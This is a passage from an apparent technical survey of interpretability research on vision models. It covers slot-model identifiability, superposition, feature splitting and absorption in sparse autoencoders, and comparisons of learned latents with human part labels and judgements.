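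The theorem applies to a model that reconstructs every image exactly, has as many latents as the true scene has variables, and has a decoder in which each pixel depends on only one slot. Such a model can't put pixels from two objects into one slot. If that slot held all the information about those pixels, too few latents would remain for the rest of the scene. If another slot held some of the information, a pixel would depend on more than one slot, which violates the condition on the decoder.

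Under this result, the model separates objects but may still mix the properties inside each slot. Objects don't have to be independent of each other, but every combination of slot values has to be possible. A car's parts don't satisfy this, because the position of the body largely fixes the position of the wheels. Under the irreducibility condition, a wheel and a body that move together also count as one object. Brady and colleagues leave hierarchies of parts and wholes to future work. Their theory doesn't fully cover occlusion, because pixels at the border between two overlapping objects depend on both. Reflections and transparent objects break the compositionality condition too.

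Brady and colleagues also trained three existing kinds of slot model on drawn shapes. Each object had five properties, but each slot had 16 latents. The spare latents seemed to hold information about other objects, which the decoder presumably didn't use when it drew the picture. This could explain why Dang-Nhu found models that outlined objects well but mixed up information about different objects.

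Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow several blocks of latents to affect the same pixel, as long as their effects add up:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Each term is an image generated from one block. Two overlapping pools of light can be written as a sum of such terms, but one ball hiding another can't, because whether the rear ball affects a pixel depends on where the front ball is. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore excluded all images with occlusion from their experiments with balls moving in two dimensions.

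The theorem guarantees that a model separates the blocks, but not the variables within a block. For two moving balls, the model represents each ball separately but may encode its position in skewed or curved coordinates. The theorem also requires the images to depend on the latents in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If the renderer were linear, a model could mix the blocks and still reproduce every image perfectly.

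In the experiments, an additive decoder and an ordinary one both reconstructed the pictures with very small errors. But on a scale where 100 means the learned blocks match the balls perfectly, the additive decoder scored 92.2 and the ordinary one 53.9. When the balls' positions depended on each other, the scores were 99.9 and 78.1. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a model has separated the objects.

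The researcher decides how finely to divide the latents into blocks. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a trade-off in which finer blocks give a more specific guarantee but fit fewer kinds of pictures. A wheel and a car body could have separate blocks if the picture were the sum of a wheel image and a body image. Single properties are harder to separate because their effects on the picture rarely add. For example, repainting a wheel changes more pixels if the wheel is large. Lachapelle and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn the right division from data.

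*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) generalizes both results by proposing that pieces of the same concept interact in more complex ways than pieces of different concepts. For example, a car can change position without affecting the street, but its front half can't move without its back half. The paper grades the interaction between two latents by how they jointly affect a pixel.

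| Order | Relation between a and b | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They never affect the same pixel | One pixel has the value a, another b |
| 1 | Their effects on a pixel add up | a + b |
| 2 | One can change the effect of the other, but only in a simple way | a × b |

Suppose latents from different slots interact at order n at most, while splitting the latents of any single slot into two groups always leaves the groups interacting at a higher order. Under some further technical conditions, a model with the same limit on interactions between its slots recovers the true slots. Brady and colleagues proved this for n = 0, 1 and 2 and conjecture that it holds for larger n. Setting n = 0 gives the 2023 theorem on slots, and n = 1 covers additive decoders. With n = 2, latents from different slots can also multiply, so objects can affect each other's appearance to some extent, but products of two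 latents still describe poorly how one object completely hides another.

To test the idea, Brady and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one penalty on the information in its latents and another on pixels that depend on several slots. On rendered scenes with shadows and reflections, the most influential slot accounted for 83.8 per cent of the influence on a pixel, on average, up from 54.8 per cent without the penalties. A more rigid decoder scored highest on this measure of separation, at 95.3 per cent, but failed to reproduce the reflections, which are a real interaction between objects.

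The principle should apply to parts and properties as well as objects, but Brady and colleagues tested it only on objects. So these theorems don't yet guarantee that a model trained on photographs will have a separate block for wheels. The proofs also set the number of latents equal to the number of true variables, but an ordinary classifier may need to represent more concepts than it has units.

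### More concepts than units

A layer with 256 units has room for at most 256 directions at right angles to each other, too few to give wheels, heads, doors and thousands of other features one each. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of directions that are only nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of units. Superposition uses these extra directions to represent more features. This causes interference, in which reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

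The smallest useful example has three features (wheel, head and leg) in two dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. In terms of the activations of two units, the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a part back, we project the activations onto its direction and replace any negative result with zero.

| Parts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Wheel reading | Head reading | Leg reading |
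|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leg | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel and head | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A part that is present alone is recovered exactly, two parts present together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Each of the two units changes with several parts, even though single parts can be read without error along three directions.

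Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains such regular shapes mathematically. If the features use all the available capacity, they must divide into groups, each spread evenly within its own separate subspace.

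Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic unit is also not proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perpendicular features can make every unit respond to several of them without any crowding.

Shi and colleagues also show that recovery depends heavily on how features are read out. If two sparse features share one dimension, a readout that replaces negatives with zero can recover both almost perfectly, whereas a linear readout explains at most half of their variance. In larger layers, for a linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation can work with a width roughly proportional to that number. This is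 a reason to use a sparse dictionary, although searching for sparse explanations has side effects.

### How a sparsity penalty splits a wheel

Suppose a network represents every wheel with a direction w and adds a second direction, s₁ or s₂, depending on which of two spoke patterns the wheel has. The three directions are orthogonal unit vectors. Each wheel then produces the activation vector w + s₁ or w + s₂. Most positions show no wheel and have zero activation, so the SAE's offset can stay at zero.

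An SAE with separate entries for w, s₁ and s₂ can rebuild both kinds of wheel perfectly. Each wheel activates two entries, each with a value of 1, for a total activation of 2.

Another dictionary has only two entries, (w + s₁)/√2 and (w + s₂)/√2. Dividing by √2 gives each entry length 1, as SAE training usually requires, because otherwise longer directions alone would lower the penalty. This dictionary also rebuilds both wheels perfectly, but it uses only one active entry per wheel, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both a penalty on total activation and a limit on the number of active entries therefore favour the combined entries. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes this problem as feature composition.

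The network in this example has one direction whose value is 1 for every wheel. The dictionary has a separate entry for each kind of wheel but none for wheels in general.

Larger dictionaries leave more room for such combinations. If wheels had ten spoke patterns and ten colours, a dictionary of separate properties would need 21 entries, including one for w, while a dictionary of combinations would need 100. With equal lengths and right angles as before, each wheel would have a total activation of 3 with separate entries and √3, or about 1.73, with a combined one. An SAE with thousands of entries has room for all 100 combinations, unlike one with only 21.

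If there are also wheels without spokes, their activation vector is w. The dictionary of combinations then needs w as a third entry, which makes it the same size as the dictionary of separate entries.

| Picture | Separate entries | Combined entries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wheel | w = 1 | w = 1 |
| First spoke pattern | w = 1, s₁ = 1 | (w + s₁)/√2 = 1.41 |
| Second spoke pattern | w = 1, s₂ = 1 | (w + s₂)/√2 = 1.41 |
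| Average total, if all are equally common | 1.67 | 1.28 |

The combined dictionary still has the lower penalty, but its w entry is now active only on plain wheels, which is called absorption. The entry points in exactly the right direction for wheels and is never active on anything else, so its precision is 1. But it is active on only a third of the wheels, so its F1 for the label "wheel" is 0.5.

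Barez and colleagues describe how to detect absorption with a linear probe. An input suggests absorption if the probe responds strongly to it, the matching latent doesn't, and another active latent points in a similar direction to the probe. Here, a probe along w reads 1 on a spoked wheel, the w latent is 0, and the active combined entry has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with w.

### From one wheel to a general theory

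The example depends on convenient lengths and angles. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that does not. It applies to any dictionary that minimizes reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation, so that no small change would improve it.

For two latents A and B, the condition depends on the values B takes when A is off, with B shifted so that its overall average is 0 and then rescaled so that its lowest possible value is −1. The range of these values must include the negative of the cosine between the two dictionary directions.

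This applies to the entries w and s₁. When the wheel latent is off, there are no spokes, so the spoke latent is always at −1. The negative cosine must therefore be −1, which means the cosine is 1 and the two directions must be identical. But w and s₁ are at right angles, so a dictionary that keeps them as separate entries can't be optimal. More generally, an optimal dictionary never has a latent that turns on only while another is on, whatever the angle between them. Splitting and absorption both avoid this by replacing the hierarchy with categories that don't overlap, such as "plain wheel", "first pattern" and "second pattern".

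Dorrell also shows that with a wide enough dictionary, splitting can continue until every data point has its own entry. If a picture activates two entries, a new entry in the direction of the picture's activation vector can reconstruct that vector with less total activation, just as 1.41 replaced 2. So the number of "wheel" latents has no natural stopping point as the dictionary grows. If the dictionary is too small to include the spoke patterns, its wheel entry has to tilt towards them, so even that entry's direction may differ from the one the network uses.

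Dorrell tested the condition on SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used in training, none of the about 14 million pairs formed from 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it. Violations appeared when the same SAE received French or German text, computer code, or activations from other layers. This is decent evidence that the condition describes trained SAEs, although it comes from language rather than vision.

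The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy it without being optimal. Dorrell also studied an idealised problem in which the code can take its best value for every input, whereas a real SAE has to compute it with an encoder. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to the training process and proves that hierarchical concepts can produce absorption at partial minima. Training can't improve these solutions by adjusting the encoder or the decoder alone, so even careful training may end in absorption.

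A stronger penalty can also have the opposite effect and merge narrow concepts into a broad one. *HiPACE* studies a family of concepts that share a parent, with k of them active at once, and calculates when a single family direction becomes cheaper than separate entries. *HiPACE* (2026) puts the threshold at

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and α is the size of what distinguishes each child from the parent. One way to read the formula is that ignoring k differences of size α adds α²k to the error but saves k − 1 active entries, each costing λ. With two active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Confusingly, *HiPACE* calls this merging "absorption" too, although here the broad direction replaces the narrow ones.

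*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that splitting in trained SAEs doesn't always increase with dictionary size. The paper tested how well latents recovered known hierarchies, such as words starting with "a" and the two-letter beginnings within that group. The F1 for the broad "a" group fell as the dictionary grew, then rose again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same sparsity as the largest ones, and the paper suggests that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This is compatible with Dorrell's result about optimal dictionaries, but it means size alone is a poor guide to how much splitting a trained SAE will show.

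### What a split says about the network

Two different networks could have produced the vectors in the wheel example. One detects wheels and spoke patterns separately and adds the results, and its later layers use w to recognize cars. The other has a separate detector for each kind of spoked wheel, and its later layers treat the two detectors' outputs as unrelated. If these detectors output w + s₁ and w + s₂, both networks have identical activations for spoked wheels, and an SAE trained on those activations would find the same entries in both. A split in the dictionary therefore does not prove that there is a split in the network.

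A linear probe doesn't distinguish the two networks, because the projection onto w is 1 for both kinds of wheel in both networks. Changing the activations along w and measuring the effect on the output could distinguish them.

Some splits do reflect how the network arranges its activations. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when latents can separate it from all other examples. In the standard form of SAE they analyse, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can isolate wheels only if a flat boundary separates all the wheels from all the other examples. If other examples surround the wheels on several sides, the SAE needs several latents, and an example counts as a wheel only when all of them are active. If other examples lie between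 two groups of wheels, no such combination can isolate "wheel", however large the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable latents can exist, but not that training will find them.

The theory suggests some ways to check why a dictionary has several "wheel" latents. If the sparsity penalty caused the split, the number of these latents should change with the penalty and the dictionary size, even when the network stays the same. A linear probe on the original activations should also detect wheels better than any single latent does. If the activations for wheels instead lie on several sides of those for other things, a linear probe should have trouble detecting wheels too.

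## Sparse dictionaries compared with human labels

In theory, a sparse dictionary can learn several latents for "wheel" even if the network represents wheels with a single direction. Comparing trained dictionaries with labelled pictures shows how well their latents match the things people name, and how many latents correspond to each name.

### Training a dictionary on pictures

To train an SAE on a vision model, researchers save one layer's activation vectors for a large collection of images, which need no labels.

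Whether a latent can locate a part depends on which vectors the SAE receives. Klotz and colleagues used the class token, so each latent had only one value per picture. Such a latent can indicate that a picture contains a bird with a striped belly, but not where the belly is. An SAE trained on patch vectors gives each latent a value at every patch, forming a map that researchers can compare with outlined parts.

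Patches also supply far more data. The bird dataset that Klotz and colleagues used has only about 6,000 training photographs, so it gives only about 6,000 class-token vectors. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 1.4 million pictures with 261 vectors each, or about 365 million vectors.

The type of SAE affects how fine-grained its entries are. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each vector and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, a common variant, keeps k on average over a batch, so a complicated picture can use more latents than a simple one. The smaller k is, the more the SAE needs entries that combine features, such as one for wheels with a particular spoke pattern.

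A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For example, the first 64 entries must reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the rest, and so must the first 128 and the first 256. A small dictionary has no room for every kind of wheel, so its best wheel entry is a broad one, and entries for spoke patterns appear only in the larger dictionaries. If the broad entry stayed at zero on spoked wheels, the small dictionary would reconstruct them badly, so this design should discourage absorption.

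### Several latents for one label

Klotz and colleagues count a latent as active on a picture whenever its value is above zero. The simplest way to match latents to labels is to pick the latent with the highest F1 for each label. Their main method can pick several:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the labelled pictures.
2. Set aside the labelled pictures on which it is active.
3. Pick the latent that best matches the labelled pictures that remain.
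4. Repeat until another latent no longer raises the F1 of the whole group, or until the group reaches a maximum size, usually three.

The group counts as active if any of its latents is active, so "or" joins the latents.

Because later latents can cover pictures that the first one misses, a latent that is incomplete but rarely wrong makes a good first choice. The method can therefore pick latents by a score that gives precision (P) more weight than recall (R):

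F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1, and Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5.

They justify using groups with the example of the "striped belly" label, because stripes and belly may have separate latents. Eight invented pictures show whether the method can handle this case.

| Pictures | "Striped belly" label | Stripes latent | Belly latent | Narrow-striped belly latent | Broad-striped belly latent |
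|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: narrow stripes on the belly | Yes | On | On | On | Off |
| 4–5: broad stripes on the belly | Yes | On | On | Off | On |
| 6: striped wings, plain belly | No | On | On | Off | Off |
| 7: striped back, belly hidden | No | On | Off | Off | Off |
| 8: no stripes, belly visible | No | Off | On | Off | Off |

Suppose the dictionary has only the stripes latent and the belly latent. Each is active on seven pictures, including all five labelled ones, so each has an F1 of 0.83. Whichever one the method picks first, the other can't add any labelled pictures. Joining them with "or" would cover all eight pictures and lower the F1 to 0.77, so the method stops at one latent. Joining them with "and" would cover pictures 1 to 6 and raise the F1 to 0.91.

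So the method can't combine stripes and belly, which is the case Klotz and colleagues use to motivate it. Their formula for the final score uses "and", but the algorithm and their later test with edited pictures both use "or", so the "and" is probably a misprint. Even "and" would get picture 6 wrong, because the stripes are on the wings. This is the binding problem again, and a class-token SAE has no spatial map to help with it.

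The method does work when a label is split by kind. Suppose the dictionary also has the two narrower latents. With β = 0.5, the narrow-striped latent scores 0.88 and the stripes latent 0.76, so the method starts with the narrow-striped one. That leaves pictures 4 and 5, which the broad-striped latent matches exactly, so the group's F1 is 1. With β = 1, the method would start with the stripes latent and get no further than an F1 of 0.83. So if groups match real labels better than single latents do, that is evidence that several latents cover different cases of a label, not that the SAE has built the label from a part and a pattern.

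### Bird attributes and everyday objects

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs, the last of which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. One set of labels was 312 bird attributes, such as the colour of the upperparts or the shape of the bill. The other was the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so only the bird labels involve parts.

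A bigger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so its best match improves by chance alone. Even an untrained SAE with random weights scored higher as its size grew. Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained SAE's score to correct for this.

Groups of up to three latents consistently beat single latents, for both vision models and both sets of labels. The gain depended on choosing latents that complement each other. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 entries trained on COCO, groups of up to ten scored 0.40 above the untrained baseline, while the ten individually best latents together scored only 0.16 above it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had found the same with AlexNet's filters.

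When the method could use up to 20 latents per label, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. However, the average score hardly improved with more than three latents.

For the bird attributes with CLIP, every type of SAE scored well below a linear probe trained on the same vectors. CLIP's class token thus contains information about these attributes that small groups of latents don't capture. The sparsity penalty may split or mix directions that a linear probe can still recover, but the probe also has the advantage of learning from the labels.

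The best dictionary size for the bird labels with CLIP was 256 for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, while JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096. The first two are smaller than the number of units in CLIP's class token, which is unusual for an SAE. The small number of bird photographs may explain these small sizes. Larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries also reconstructed the vectors of new bird pictures less accurately, a sign of overfitting. On COCO, which is larger and more varied, these two methods' matches to the labels stayed stable or improved as the dictionaries grew.

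Some failures involve parts. For "orange upperparts", three of the four pictures that most activated the matched latents showed birds that were orange underneath instead. The latents seem to represent orange plumage without its location, as with the striped wings. For "sports ball", all four top pictures showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. For "striped breast", the latents looked right and some of the labels looked wrong, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad latent.

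### Changing one attribute

A latent that responds to tennis can match the label "sports ball" well because the two usually occur together. To separate such concepts, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled attribute or object. In the bird pairs, the model changed one attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and kept the bird, pose and background. In the COCO pairs, it removed one kind of object. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs remained. People checked every COCO pair, but up to about a tenth of the bird pairs may still contain faulty edits.

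For each pair, a group of matched latents scores +1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The final score is the average for the attribute the edit adds minus the average for the attribute it removes.

Suppose that in ten pairs of pictures, a solid breast changes to a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in six pairs and never switches off, so its average is 0.6. The "solid" group switches off in five pairs and on in one, so its average is −0.4. The score is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, out of a possible 2. The COCO edits only remove things, so their highest possible score is 1.

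SAEs that matched human labels better did not always respond better to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird photographs, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 entries, but the edit score peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the edit scores of TopK and BatchTopK rose until about 512 to 1,024 entries and then declined, although match quality did not decline. JumpReLU's edit score declined only at 4,096 entries. With DINOv2, the declines were milder, and the edit score of Matryoshka SAEs on the bird photographs rose with dictionary size.

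Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate dictionary sizes. This advice is reasonable for these datasets, but the best size depends on the type of SAE, the vision model and the amount of data, so 512 entries won't always be best. A larger dictionary also contains more latents that match the labels by accident, and an edit reveals that the match is accidental.

As a check, they measured how often an edit flipped groups for attributes it should have left alone. This happened in 12 per cent of cases on COCO and 21 per cent on the bird pictures. They regard these rates as low, but changing a bird's breast pattern still flipped about one in five unrelated groups. Faulty edits may account for some of the flips.

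They also tested whether evaluation scores could tell trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. The matching score dropped clearly for both, and the edit score fell to nearly zero. Three existing measures did worse:

- The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating pictures are to each other, barely distinguished trained SAEs from the others on either dataset.
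- The feature monosemanticity score, which trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, failed on the bird labels but worked on COCO.
- CKNNA, which measures whether pictures with similar activations remain similar in the SAE's code, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The last result makes sense, because an untrained SAE can preserve which pictures are close together without having a latent for anything in particular.

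### What a dictionary of 32,000 entries contains

Fel and colleagues trained their dictionary on DINOv2's patches, its class token and its four registers, extra vectors that don't correspond to any patch. The dictionary has 32,000 entries, with about eight active for each vector. Retraining an SAE often produces different entries, so a "wheel" entry might exist in one run and not in the next. To make the results more stable, Fel and colleagues required every entry to be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

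Entries were ranked for each task by multiplying their average activation by how strongly they affect a linear readout for the task. For classification, the most important entries include some that represent objects and their parts. But for several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three is an "Elsewhere" entry, which is active almost everywhere except on the animal. Masking the rabbit stops its Elsewhere entry from activating in the rest of the picture, so these entries are not simply background detectors.

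An Elsewhere entry for rabbits would have an IoU close to 0 with the outline of a rabbit, but it could have a high F1 for whether the picture contains one, because attention passes information about the rabbit to other patches. A map therefore shows where an entry is active, which may not be where the evidence for it is.

For segmentation, where the task is to outline objects, the 50 most important entries all follow edges, including the borders of animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. Such an entry would match the label "ear" badly because it covers only the ear's rim and also covers the rims of other things, but it would help to find where an ear ends. Fel and colleagues identified these families largely by inspecting maps, so their study does not show how many of the 32,000 entries match a labelled part.

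Some entries represent something other than parts. Hundreds are active only on the registers and seem to represent properties of the whole picture, such as lighting and motion blur. Three are active across the entire dataset and represent whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the picture.

Each entry spreads over many of DINOv2's 768 units, so searching for parts one unit at a time would miss most of them. Some entries form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Because a latent can't be negative, the SAE needs two entries for what could be one direction in the network, with white at one end and black at the other. This is another reason a dictionary can contain more entries than the network has directions.

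### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues found more pairs of closely aligned entries in a sparse dictionary for DINOv2 than in a random dictionary. Few such pairs would be expected if DINOv2 stored its features along nearly perpendicular directions. The entries important for one task also tended to lie in a small subspace. The researchers propose that concepts are regions of the activation space instead of directions.

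Their argument starts with attention. An attention step has several heads, and each head outputs a weighted average of vectors:

y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where the weights α are never negative and add up to 1. With three vectors, every possible output lies inside the triangle that they form. The step then adds up the outputs of its heads. The set of all totals from adding one point from each shape is called a Minkowski sum, so they call the proposal the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

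An image patch on a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals, a point near "brown" in a region for colours, and a point near "fluffy" in a region for textures. The corners of each region are called archetypes. In this view, a patch is most rabbit-like at the rabbit archetype, and pushing its activations further in the same direction takes them outside the range of real images. If the concept were a direction instead, a higher value would always mean more of it.

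They offer three pieces of evidence, which they call preliminary. Straight lines between two patch vectors quickly leave the area where real vectors lie, but paths through neighbouring vectors stay close to it. Archetypes also tend to be active in groups, as the hypothesis predicts. About ten archetypes per picture can rebuild its patch vectors as well as the SAE does. This comparison is uneven because the ten archetypes are specific to one picture, while the SAE's dictionary has to work for all pictures. The argument from attention is also incomplete, because a layer's activations contain contributions from earlier layers and from steps other than attention.

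If the hypothesis is right, the activations of one layer may not be enough to recover the concepts. Fel and colleagues prove that the same shape can usually come from different sets of regions. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles or of three line segments. A researcher who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the network combines two properties with three archetypes each or three properties with two each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to tell which combination the network uses.

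### Local and global latents

Elsewhere entries raise the question of how much of the picture a patch latent depends on. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this its information scope in *Beyond Semantics*. To test it, they take two crops of a picture, offset diagonally by one patch, so that most patches contain the same pixels in both crops. Only the positions of these patches and a thin strip of their surroundings differ.

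They then compare a latent's maps on the shared patches. The score is the average distance that activation has to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared area. It is 0 if the activation stays on the same wheel and close to 1 if it moves to the opposite corner. They average the score over the five pictures that activate the latent most.

Ro and colleagues call latents with low scores local, and most latents in three versions of CLIP were local. In CLIP-B/16, 17,329 of the 24,576 latents were local and 7,247 were global. The global latents were active mainly on a few patches with unusually large vectors, often in plain areas of background. Earlier work had linked such patches to information about the whole picture, so if a global latent matched "wheel", its map would be a poor guide to where the wheel is.

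Removing the local latents from CLIP-B/16's patch vectors cut the mean IoU of a linear segmentation probe from 25.9 to 11.7 per cent, while removing the global latents left it almost unchanged at 26.0. The local group is more than twice as large, which may explain some of the difference. The pattern was less consistent for classification. In a version of CLIP that takes larger images, removing either group raised accuracy.

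These results don't include part labels. The score measures whether a latent stays in place, which is not quite the same as how much of the picture it depends on. An Elsewhere entry depends on an animal in another part of the picture, but it would probably count as local because shifting the frame by one patch hardly moves the background.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train separate dictionaries for the two scales. For CLIP, the local one has 8,192 entries for patches, and the global one has 2,048 entries for the vector of the whole picture. A matrix of links, C, then predicts the global latents from the local ones:

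predicted global latents = ReLU(C × average local latents + b)

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero and b is a learned offset. The links can't be negative, and a penalty pushes about 99 per cent of them to zero. After learning the links, training alternates between adjusting the local dictionary to fit them and readjusting the links. A global latent for birds might link to local latents for wings, heads and tails.

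They tested this on PartImageNet, which has 11 broad kinds of object and 40 parts, each belonging to one kind. For each part, they chose the local latent whose map correlated best with the part's outline, and for each kind of object, the best global latent. Of the 440 possible links between these latents, 40 are correct. The table compares the learned links with two methods that only count which latents are active together, the second of which adjusts for how common each latent is. The counts were calculated from the published precision and recall for BatchTopK SAEs.

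| Vision model | Method | Correct links found | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Learned links | About 36 | About 4 |
| CLIP | Co-occurrence | 25 | 5 |
| CLIP | Co-occurrence beyond chance | 12 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | Learned links | About 30 | About 11 |
| DINOv2 | Co-occurrence | 15 | 2 |
| DINOv2 | Co-occurrence beyond chance | About 11 | 0 |

CLIP's low count of only four false links also suggests that most of the chosen latents are specific to one kind of object, such as "bird head" instead of "head". If one latent served both bird heads and fish heads, its links to "bird" and "fish" would each count once as correct and once as false, so there can't be many such latents. The selection didn't penalise general head latents, because it looked only at pictures containing the part in question. AlexNet had wheel filters that served both cars and bicycles, but a transformer's patches also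 carry information about the rest of the object, which makes it easier to tell a bird's head from a fish's.

The latents' maps also match PartImageNet's part outlines better than those of an earlier SAE for patches, scoring 49.1 with CLIP and 49.3 with DINOv2, against 32.2. Their consistency scores, which measure whether the same latents respond to the same part in different pictures, were only 21.8 and 26.6. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but we would expect low consistency if different latents cover the same part in different pictures.

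Part latents are also hard to name automatically. Benou and Riklin Raviv treated the 40 labelled outlines as perfect part latents and tried to name them from a list of 51 words. CLIP-Dissect, which works on whole images, got 15 right and gave 11 the name of the whole object. A version that compares words with individual patches got 18 right and gave 8 the name of the whole object. An automatic label of "car" is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents whole cars, since even a perfect latent for side mirrors might get it.

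They also suppressed individual part latents inside the outlines of their parts. Suppressing the latent for a snake's body lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average, while suppressing random latents had almost no effect. But a snake is nearly all body, so this is close to removing the whole object. The change passed through the learned links to a classifier built on the global latents, so the experiment tests how that classifier uses the part latent, not how CLIP does.

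### Dictionaries of dictionaries

In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) group latents by similarity instead of by scale. They train one SAE on the visual activations of language models that accept pictures, and a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the first. The second SAE can take these entries as input because each is a vector of the same length as the original activations. If the entries for trucks and jeeps point in similar directions, the second SAE can represent both with one entry for vehicles. The two SAEs train together, so the second also influences which entries the first learns.

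This could help repair splitting by reuniting several "wheel" latents under one broader entry. But it groups latents by similarity, so it is better suited to kinds of object than to parts of an object. A truck and a jeep may have similar directions, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a wheel and a door, even though both belong to a car. Benou and Riklin Raviv's links can connect the wheel and the door to the car because the links depend on what appears in the same picture.

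Zhao and colleagues measure whether the latents in a group respond to similar pictures, on a scale where 1 means their average pictures are the same. *SAE++* scored highest for all three language models and all four picture collections tested. With the model Qwen3-VL and ImageNet pictures, its average was 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a Matryoshka SAE. But the median for *SAE++* was almost 1, so in at least half of its groups the latents responded to nearly the same pictures. Grouping near-duplicates is useful if a dictionary has split one concept into many latents, but it is easier than grouping different concepts that have something in common, such as trucks and jeeps.

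They also added concepts such as "table" to the model's answers by raising the relevant latents. Raising all the latents in a group succeeded in 71.0 per cent of cases, compared with 59.9 per cent for the best single latent in the group. Removing a concept succeeded in 40.1 per cent of cases with the group and 34.1 per cent with the best single latent. The advantage of groups suggests that several latents share the concept, but groups may also do better because changing more latents alters the activations more.

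## Human judgements of units and directions

Tests that compare units with labelled concepts miss units that respond to things nobody labelled, such as the corners of rooms. Human experiments avoid this problem by testing whether people can recognise what the pictures that activate a unit have in common. Unlike the annotators who named AlexNet's filters, participants usually don't have to put the pattern into words.

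### Choosing the matching picture

In the standard task, a participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very weakly. Two new pictures, one of each kind, appear between the groups, and the participant picks the one that should activate the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The choice is easy if all nine strongly activating pictures show wheels, and harder if they show a mixture of cat faces and car fronts.

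The pattern doesn't need a name, so a unit that responds to glossy surfaces could score as high as one that responds to wheels. A high score is evidence that the unit's top pictures look alike, but not that the unit represents a part.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this task to compare nine networks. It tested about 84 units per network, with 30 people judging each unit. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were real pictures. Networks with more parameters or more training data did no better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), a network from 2014. Synthetic pictures, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped less than real ones.

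Those figures come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new pictures are also from the extremes of the unit's range. For two networks, the team also used slightly less extreme new pictures, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Participants could recognise a unit's most extreme pictures without understanding how it responds to others.

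The top nine pictures may also show only one of several kinds of thing that activate a unit, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 on wheels and 8 on clock faces. If the dataset has plenty of wheels, no clock will be among the top pictures, and participants can get every answer right without learning that the unit also responds to clocks.

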